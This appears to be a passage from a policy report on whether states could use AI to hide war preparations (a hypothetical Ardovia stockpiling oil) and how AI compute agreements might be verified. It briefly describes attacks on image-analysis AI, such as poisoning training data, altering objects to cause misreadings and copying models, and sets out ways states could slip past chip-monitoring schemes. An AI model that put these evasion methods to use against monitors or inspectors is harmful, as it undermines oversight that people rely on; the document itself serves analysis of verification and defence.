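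The searchers' own AI is another target. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is about attacks on AI that analyses satellite images. An earlier conference abstract, *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (He, 2025), lists four threats. Attackers might corrupt the examples a model learns from, or change how an object looks so that the finished model misreads it. They might also work out what data the model was trained on, or copy the model, which would let them practise against it in private.

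Researchers have shown that such attacks can work in tests. The Debrief reported on a study by universities in Xi'an and Hong Kong that found image-analysis models highly vulnerable to manipulation. Fooling a rival's secret model is much harder without knowing how it works or seeing its answers. Proposed defences include controlling the quality of data and models, training analysts to recognise the problem and planning for failures. A rival can also compare sources. If its software mistakes a fuel tank for a warehouse, the exporting country's records can still show where the oil went.

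### Geist's argument

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that more sensors and faster computers won't reveal everything an opponent is doing. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains Geist's two main reasons.

First, some of the information is wrong because of faulty sensors, mistakes or deliberate lies. To decide which reports to believe, an analyst needs a theory of which sources are reliable, and can't get that theory from the same doubtful reports.

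Second, putting the reports together can take an impossible amount of computing. If ten reports might each be true or false, there are 1,024 combinations. With 50 reports, there are more than a million billion. There are often shortcuts, but the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large case quickly. Lin points out that this result concerns the worst cases. Real situations may be easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough.

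Geist was writing mainly about the hunt for nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, which can move before anyone finishes the calculation. Ardovia's oil tanks will stay put for years, so his second reason matters much less for them. His first reason still applies, because Ardovia's neighbours could count the tanks perfectly and still be wrong about the strait because they believed a forged cabinet paper.

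Geist also expects the hiding side to respond. It knows its own forces and can test a disguise on them, while the searcher has to guess. In an earlier article, *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) imagined "fog of war machines", automated planners that use decoys and fake signals to confuse an enemy. Geist has since worked on the same idea at RAND with Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026). According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, their report describes software that would run swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and time troop movements for when no satellite is overhead.

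This is fairly convincing for an army in the field, because the enemy already knows the army exists and only has to be confused about where it is. Ardovia, by contrast, wants its neighbours to see nothing worth investigating, and a burst of contradictory signals from its oil ports would make them curious. Dull, consistent paperwork would suit it better, and language models are good at producing that. But the paperwork would have to agree with tanker tracks and foreign export records that Ardovia doesn't control. Geist and Blumenthal themselves warn that a deception is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it.

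### Allison and Herzog's model

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of the contest between hiding and finding covert nuclear weapons programmes. They present it as a way to compare assumptions and don't claim it predicts the future.

They give hiding capability, P, a starting score of 20 and let it rise along a smooth S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5 × exp(−g × t))

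Here t is the number of years after 2025 and g is the growth rate. The curve is smooth because companies keep improving AI and other useful technology whether or not anybody wants a bomb. In the baseline, g is 0.23, so P doubles about every three years at first.

Detection capability, D, starts at 50 and jumps to 55 after three years and 59 after seven. Allison and Herzog argue that governments usually improve detection after a shock. For example, inspectors gained wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

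The gap is P minus D. It starts at −30, which means that searchers are well ahead. It determines the chance of detecting an attempt:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × gap))

Searchers detect 98 per cent of attempts when they lead by 10 points, 55 per cent when the two sides are level, and 12 per cent when hiders lead by 10 points. Allison and Herzog assume that searchers always have at least a 10 per cent chance of detecting an attempt.

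Finally, they assume that states around the world make 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every 20 years. They multiply this rate by the chance of escaping detection at each moment and add up the results over ten years to get R(10), the average number of attempts that would go undetected in that time.

In the baseline, hiders overtake searchers when P reaches 55. This happens when exp(−0.23 × t) = 0.236, so t is about 6.3 years. Searchers catch nearly every attempt until then, but nearly 90 per cent escape in the remaining 3.7 or so of the ten years. R(10) is therefore roughly 0.05 × 0.9 × 3.7, or 0.17, and the chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − exp(−0.17), or 16 per cent.

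Allison and Herzog also try two faster rates of growth. In each case they then add a "moonshot", a large early investment that raises D by 12 points in year one and by 10 points in each of years three and six, and makes detection more sensitive to the gap. The table gives their probabilities and the overtaking dates that follow from their equations.

| AI progress | P first doubles about every | Hiders overtake | Chance of an undetected attempt in ten years | Hiders overtake, with moonshot | Chance, with moonshot |
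|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 6.3 years | 16% | 10.3 years | 0.3% |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 4.4 years | 23% | 7.2 years | 12% |
| Transformative | 7 months | 1.1 years | 33% | 1.4 years | 32% |

The investment buys about four years in the slowest case and four months in the fastest.

These figures assume that states try equally often whatever their chances of success. In another version, the rate of attempts rises to as much as four times its starting level once hiders are far ahead. The transformative case then gives an R(10) of 1.44 and a 76 per cent chance of at least one undetected attempt. With the moonshot, the chance is 59 per cent.

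### How far to trust the numbers

Equation 2 in the article, an earlier version of the detection formula, has the opposite sign from equation 5, the version given above. If equation 2 were right, searchers would catch more attempts as they fell further behind. The article's results and text match equation 5, so the sign in equation 2 is almost certainly a misprint. The figures for states that try more often are also slightly off. For the fastest case, the article reports 1.44, but its printed equations give 1.34.

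The starting scores matter more. The scores of 20 for hiding capability and 50 for detection are guesses, and they have no units. If P started at 30, hiders would overtake searchers after about four years and R(10) would be 0.27, slightly more than in the disruptive case. The result therefore depends as much on the guesses about today's capabilities as on how fast AI is assumed to improve.

The rate of attempts is another guess. Allison and Herzog take ten technically advanced states and give each a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret programme in a given year, or 0.05 attempts a year in total. They check this against programmes that came to light after 1991, but that count leaves out any that are still secret. At that rate, R(10) can't exceed 0.45 however good AI becomes, so the most alarming results come from assuming that more states would try.

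All of these results depend on the 10 per cent floor. Allison and Herzog write that raising it to 15 per cent would halve R(10) in the fastest cases. By their equations, it would cut R(10) by only about 6 per cent, because the share of attempts that escape would fall from 90 to 85 per cent at most. But the floor could be much too low, because the model gives searchers one chance to catch each attempt, while a real programme lasts for years. If a programme needed five years and searchers had a separate 10 per cent chance each year, they would catch 41 per cent of programmes even when hiders were far ahead.

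The case for early investment still holds, but it is weaker. Over 15 years instead of ten, with no further upgrades, the moonshot would cut undetected attempts in the slowest case by a little under half, not by 98 per cent. Allison and Herzog also conclude that, when growth is steep, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling its size does. In the fastest case, bringing the first ordinary upgrade forward keeps searchers ahead for about seven weeks longer. In the slowest case it makes no difference, because searchers are ahead in those years anyway, but doubling the upgrade's size keeps them ahead for more than a year longer. An upgrade has to arrive before hiders catch up, but if it does, its size matters more than its date.

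The biggest uncertainty is how fast AI improves hiding. Allison and Herzog base the seven-month doubling on how fast some AI capabilities have been growing. But AI could easily become twice as good at writing software without making a uranium plant half as visible.

### Do states absorb technology slowly?

Montgomery expects new technology to have little net effect on either side. A state has to get hold of it, put it to use and fit it into an existing programme, and its rivals then respond. Many efforts fail along the way.

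Montgomery's main example is the network of A.Q. Khan, who stole plans for uranium centrifuges from the European company Urenco and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco had already abandoned the design, the plans were incomplete, and Khan lacked the designers' know-how. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan's centrifuge took six years to develop, compared with an average of two for simpler home-grown designs. Spies could also follow the network's shipments. In 2003, American and British intelligence tracked parts from the factory to a ship bound for Libya.

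Allison and Herzog reply that AI, unlike a centrifuge, is a general-purpose commercial product, so most states will already have people who use it. They add that AI can supply some of the know-how that Khan's customers lacked. They compare these users to the drone-racing hobbyists who became the core of the Ukrainian army's drone operations.

The reply makes a strong case that officials could start using AI quickly, as the Chinese military's requests for DeepSeek tools suggest, but a weaker case that they could fit it into a large secret programme. Slow absorption would also hold back the searchers. Allison and Herzog note that legal, commercial and bureaucratic obstacles can keep inspection agencies from using promising software for years. If both sides are slow, the faster one has the advantage, and a small planning team can change its methods faster than an international agency.

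### From uranium to oil, chips and plans

The model fits some parts of Ardovia's strategy much better than others. It fits the oil poorly because AI can't reduce the space that 180 million barrels take up. Montgomery makes a similar point about 3D printing, noting that a building full of printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as a building full of ordinary ones. The ability to hide oil would therefore grow slowly, while AI makes storage tanks and tankers cheaper to watch. But the searchers may start with only a small lead, as the disagreements over China's oil stocks suggest.

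Computing capacity fits the model more closely. As chips become more efficient, the amount of computing a government can hide rises fairly smoothly, like P, while detection improves in jumps as new sensors arrive. But the model leaves out the searchers' other method, which is counting the chips.

The plan itself hardly fits, because better image analysis wouldn't help find it and there is no reason to think searchers start 30 points ahead. AI can sort stolen files and intercepted messages faster, but someone has to get them first.

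Ardovia has to hide both the oil and the data centre. If its neighbours had an independent 40 per cent chance of finding each, they would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one.

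## Could states verify a promise not to pursue such a strategy?

Ardovia's neighbours would have a better chance of finding its oil and its data centre if Ardovia had agreed to let inspectors in. An agreement could make large collections of AI chips much harder to hide, and could do the same for oil if governments accepted enough inspections. But inspectors would have no way to rule out a covert strategy. Ardovia's plan to seize the strait might exist only in an AI model's stored files or in the minds of a few ministers.

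### What a government could promise

Inspectors can check a promise only if it is about something they can count or measure. For example, Ardovia could promise to hold no more than 60 million barrels of oil, and inspectors could measure the level in every tank and in the caverns that satellites can't see into. They would need a complete list of sites, and the agreement would have to say whether diesel, petrol and companies' own stocks counted toward the limit.

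Members of the International Energy Agency promise to hold oil equal to at least 90 days of net imports, so a member that secretly held far more would still be keeping its promise. Few governments would accept an upper limit, because a country might need the same oil to survive a blockade or get through a hard winter. They might more readily agree to report large purchases, as American grain exporters have had to do since the Soviet deals of 1972.

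| Promise | What inspectors could check | What they could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hold no more than a set amount of oil | Levels in declared tanks and caverns | Undeclared caverns, fuel held by companies |
| Report every large AI data centre | Chips, power and cooling at each site | Small sites, chips in crates |
| Train no AI model above a set size | What the declared chips have been running | Training on undeclared chips |
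| Not use AI to plan a war | Very little | A few chips running an existing model |

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could restrict leading models specialised for military purposes, perhaps by limiting the weapons data used to train them. They add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow uses. Ardovia's planners wouldn't need a specialised model, because a general one can work out how long the country's diesel would last. Testing the AI products Ardovia sells to the public wouldn't help either, because its planning system wouldn't be among them.

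### Declared computers and hidden ones

Baker and colleagues propose a scheme in which owners would report their large collections of AI chips and what they had used them for. Inspectors would then check that the declared computing followed the rules and that there was no undeclared large-scale computing.

Ardovia could cheat on either. It could describe a war-planning job as a weather forecast, or honestly report a training run and hope nobody noticed it broke a rule. It could leave some of the work at a declared site out of its reports, or build a site it didn't report. If Ardovia were sensible, it would choose the method inspectors were least likely to catch. If they caught 90 per cent of false reports but only 25 per cent of hidden sites, it would build a hidden site, and raising the 90 per cent to 99 would make no difference.

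Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then sign a certificate showing which code and data produced a model. This layer could give inspectors the most complete picture of a chip's work, but they would be relying on hardware that the inspected state or its suppliers might have altered. Such features also have a mixed record. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this kind of technology. If a flaw is in the hardware, the owner may have to replace the chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

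Two other layers use separate devices, which both sides would examine beforehand. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, so inspectors could check whether it matched the declared job. The strongest taps require redesigned equipment, and none is useful if the data is encrypted and inspectors don't have the key.

Sensors could measure the chips' power use instead. If the declared jobs explained only 70 per cent of the electricity, the owner would have to account for the other 30. Trusted computers could also repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run to see whether they got roughly the same result. But these measurements have a margin of error, and a job small enough to fall within it could go undetected. At a site as large as Ardovia's, an error of 1 per cent equals 1,000 H100-equivalents running full time, far more than its planners would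 need.

The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. These need no new hardware, so states could start using them quickly. Large AI projects also have many potential informants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, and these lists leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. However, nobody knows how reliably such people would talk, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to leave fewer of them.

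Most of the devices are useful only on chips that inspectors have already located. To find the others, Baker and colleagues propose following chips from the factory to their destruction and checking random samples along the way. Alternatively, manufacturers could build servers that stop working unless they receive regular approval. Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme, because a government could put its data centre underground or underwater. Inspectors might still find an underwater site through the people involved, since few companies know how to build one.

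*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also recommends tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and many small sites may soon be able to train a model together. Scher and Thiergart add that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready yet. For example, inspectors could count the chips in a building today and install cameras to check that they stay there.

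One of their most promising ideas is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. The chips could still answer questions but would be very inefficient in a large training run. This would help stop Ardovia from secretly training a leading model, but not from using AI to plan in secret, because its planners need only the answers.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually use all six layers to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI. They base this on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, not on trials. They expect cheaters could get around the layers based on chips and devices until research progresses substantially.

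### What a strict treaty would require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go further and provide a full draft treaty. They work at MIRI, an institute that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Their draft gives a good idea of how intrusive a strict agreement would be, though it isn't about covert national strategies.

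The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a hundredth of the number used in a recent leading run. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips in one place or network must keep them in a declared facility, and owners must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The treaty text gives states 120 days to find and gather all these clusters, but a timetable in an appendix allows two years for the smallest.

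Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. An executive council could limit how many the world made each year, so that no state could build up a stockpile and then leave the treaty. These chip rules would affect Ardovia most, because it buys all its chips abroad and would have to show where each shipment had gone.

The draft repeats the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's ban on deliberate concealment and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If there is credible evidence of a secret site, the council can demand access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But the council has to agree unanimously, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

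The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own verification efforts and see all the information the treaty organisation collects. A refusal would also look suspicious. But how the two would check each other is still largely unsolved. Koopmanschap and Barten list it among the questions their survey of verification methods doesn't answer, along with what should happen after someone detects a violation.

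Scher and colleagues also rate methods by the size of the cluster inspectors want to find. They consider satellite images very useful for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000 and not useful at 100. This fits the rough limit other researchers have found. They rate sales records and whistleblowers as very useful for clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents. These ratings are judgements, and nobody has tested them against a government that was trying to hide its chips.

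Even if the treaty worked perfectly, Ardovia could keep 16 H100-equivalents in a ministry basement without telling anyone. Those chips could produce about 30 chatbot replies a second, by the earlier estimate. The draft is written to let people keep using existing models, so planning with one would be legal too.

### Catching covert projects

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Research can be even harder to detect than training. Scher cites a study of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of them.

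Twelve of the 28 methods are for organisations that have declared themselves, such as placing auditors in AI companies or having software review their code. Five cover the use of declared chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. The other eight are aimed at covert projects:

- protecting and rewarding whistleblowers
- spying on organisations and people already considered risky
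- searching for risky ones that nobody has identified yet
- interviewing researchers and officials
- international search warrants and inspections
- public orders from leaders that nobody may join a secret project
- lie detectors
- sting operations, in which undercover officials offer chips or jobs to would-be cheaters

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best. Rewards for whistleblowers would be modelled on an American programme for reporting financial crime, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The funding would be difficult to copy, because Ardovia is unlikely to pay a fine. An informant there would also need to get their family out of the country, so Scher suggests extending asylum to relatives.

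Some of the other methods are weaker. Scher acknowledges that scientists haven't established that lie detectors are reliable for screening people. Short-notice inspections have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member request one anywhere in another member's territory, but no state has ever done so.

Methods that depend on people are the only ones on the list with a reasonable chance of exposing Ardovia's aim, because an informant can reveal an oil reserve or a war plan as easily as a secret laboratory. But AI may weaken these methods the most, if it lets a government plan with fewer people. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and expects them to matter more once AI can do most research itself, because a covert project would then need computers but hardly any experts.

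### Combining several methods

Suppose inspectors use three independent methods to look for Ardovia's data centre. Chip tracking has a 50 per cent chance of finding it within a year, and satellites and whistleblowers each have a 30 per cent chance. These figures are invented. The chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24.5 per cent, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 76 per cent.

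The combined chance of detection is lower if one deception can defeat several methods. Ardovia might put the chips in a telephone company's building and tell the technicians they are maintaining telephone equipment. If that story fools either both the satellite analysts and the technicians or neither, satellites and whistleblowers together give no better chance of detection than one of them alone. The combined chance falls to 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65 per cent. If the telephone company could also explain the chip purchases, so that all three methods tended to fail together, the chance could be as low as 50 per cent, the same as from tracking chips alone.

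Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each method flags an innocent country in 5 per cent of years, at least one of the three will do so in about 14 per cent. Inspectors could wait until two methods agreed before accusing anyone, which would reduce false alarms to less than 1 per cent of years. But their chance of catching a real site would fall from 76 to 30 per cent.

### Iraq

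Governments made both kinds of mistake about Iraq. Before 1991, Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked its declared nuclear material but did little to look for undeclared activity. They found nothing seriously wrong. Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium at the time, partly with electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, the same complex the inspectors were visiting.

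Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. The IAEA's board then reaffirmed in 1992 that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, under which states provide more information and let inspectors look for undeclared nuclear material. States can choose whether to accept the protocol. Inspectors may question a site's operators during these inspections, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for interviewing AI researchers.

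In 2002 the American and British governments said that Iraq was again pursuing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The evidence for a nuclear programme included aluminium tubes that some analysts thought were for uranium centrifuges, and documents about buying uranium from Niger. Inspectors returned that November. In March 2003, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that the documents were fake, that the tubes seemed to be for rockets, and that there was no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

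The inspectors were right about the nuclear programme in 2003, but a search that finds nothing convinces only some people. Suppose a search has a 76 per cent chance of finding a real programme, as in the example above, and never raises a false alarm. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the programme exists should lower that to about 20 per cent if the search finds nothing. Someone who starts at 90 per cent should still be 69 per cent sure. The failure before 1991 gave people a reason to start with a high estimate and to doubt that inspectors would find anything.

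### Access that reassures and access that exposes

Iraq also made itself look guilty by obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it did so because it feared the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Iraq also had reason to doubt that full cooperation would ever get sanctions lifted.

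Coe and Vaynman think the same dilemma explains why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. The inspected state has to be open enough for others to detect cheating, but the same openness can reveal how to attack it. If Ardovia were honest but had only 30 days of oil, it would have good reason to keep inspectors away from its tanks, because the inspectors would learn that a 31-day blockade might succeed.

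Their mathematical model begins with a deal that has no inspections. Leaving out their adjustment for the value of time, the deal can hold only if:

(s + c × (1 − s)) × V ≥ s × G − k

Here s is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and c is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. V is the most the cheater could lose if the deal collapsed, G is what it would gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from ending the deal, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

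If s is 0.1, G is 100 and k is 1, cheating is worth 9. With a V of 30, the deal can hold if the other state's chance of detecting an attempt, c, is at least 22 per cent. With a V of 15, c must be at least 56 per cent. If satellites and spies can't provide that, the states need inspections to raise c. But inspections may also improve the inspecting state's chances in a war, which would give it a reason to break the deal itself. Sometimes any access that reveals enough to make the deal hold is also too dangerous to allow.

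The model assumes that a state can miss secret arming but never detects arming that isn't happening, so it leaves out mistakes like the one about the aluminium tubes. The history fits the rest of the argument fairly well. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France wanted them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful limits covered the construction of large warships, which spies could check without inspections. Most American-Soviet agreements in the Cold War also covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

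Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the dilemma is worse for some technologies. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is common throughout the economy and the armed forces, a close look exposes many unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies and found the following pattern:

| | Few other uses | Used widely |
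|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles: best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: hardly any agreements |

They call the bottom right-hand corner of this table a "dead zone". They rated each technology only as high or low on each measure, and they accept that politics also affects whether states can agree. But oil would clearly belong in the dead zone, because oil for a war looks the same as oil for buses and almost every industry uses it. Planning with AI would belong there too. Large computing clusters are a little easier to verify because they are big and distinctive, though the same chips can do civilian and military work.

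### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not the results of a scientific calculation. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

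A hypothetical example shows why science couldn't settle the matter. Suppose there are 50 suspicious tremors a year, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three inspections have a 6 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven have a 14 per cent chance. If the cheater needs five tests a year, the chances of finding at least one rise to 28 and 55 per cent. Whether 28 per cent is enough to deter cheating depends on how badly the cheater wants the tests and what would happen if it were caught.

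Daley mainly argues that the problems of verifying an AI agreement make each other worse. A state that fears spying limits what inspectors can see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in other countries use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and so increase the fear of spying. In the debate over nuclear tests, for example, opponents stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but they tended to assume that everything would go right for the cheater.

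AI could speed up the cycle. Better software can find violations in less data, but can also extract more secrets from the same data. A state has to consider what a rival might learn in ten years from records it hands over today. Daley therefore thinks better monitoring could reduce the number of agreements both sides would accept.

The Cold War suggests a limit to this argument. Satellites greatly improved monitoring and made agreements easier. But states could do little to stop satellites from passing overhead, whereas they can refuse to let inspectors connect equipment to their computers. So Daley's cycle is more likely to affect checks that need the state's permission.

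### Ways to slow the cycle

Daley wants equipment that can separate evidence of cheating from other information and let the inspected state see what the equipment has collected. A device at Ardovia's data centre might report only whether any training run had exceeded the limit. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unrelated information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a determined government.

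This approach works much better for a rule about the size of a training run, where compliance is clear-cut, than for a rule about purpose. In principle, an AI auditor could read everything that Ardovia's officials asked their planning system, report only whether they were preparing a war, and then have its memory erased. Baker and colleagues discuss such auditors, though for rules on models and data. But Ardovia would have to let the auditor read its most secret files, and a plan to survive a blockade looks much the same whether the country expects to start the war or to be attacked. The officials could also disguise their questions or use an undeclared computer.

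Daley also recommends that governments, companies and independent scientists test the equipment together before negotiators take firm positions. Scientists from many countries did this for nuclear tests, and the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty used many of their ideas. Their work took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI. Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially and that researchers can revise.

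Finally, inspectors have to find cheating while there is time to respond. If they discover a forbidden model after someone has trained and copied it, Daley writes, they have "information, not a warning". By the draft treaty's figures, Ardovia's 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the treaty's training limit in less than three hours, but states would update their lists of chips only every 90 days. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor the chips continuously, or find them before anyone switched them on. The neighbours would have much more time to respond to the oil stockpile. If they discovered it two years into the three years of buying, they could still fill their own reserves and warn Ardovia off.

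### Where the proposals stand

By December 2026, no states had agreed to anything like this for AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. Research funding has also been small. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of chip-monitoring devices and another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025, about the price of a few hundred H100s.

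Calls to slow down AI have grown much stronger. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed American laws that would put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Although these proposals address dangerous models rather than oil reserves or war plans, evaluators who worked inside American companies would gain practical experience that an international inspectorate would need.

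Tension between the great powers doesn't rule out an agreement. States have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calmer ones, according to an article in War on the Rocks. They could start with a modest deal, such as Daley's example, in which the United States and China would tell each other about large training runs in advance, without limiting them. He thinks such a deal would appeal only to states that would rather avoid surprises than try for a decisive lead.

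Ardovia's government needs surprise, so it has no honest reason to join such a deal. It might sign anyway to look peaceful, as the Soviet Union did with the treaty against biological weapons in 1972. Its signature could still help its neighbours, because an unreported data centre would have far fewer innocent explanations if Ardovia had promised to report its data centres. Some would remain, since a government may obstruct inspectors even when it has no weapons to hide, as Iraq did.
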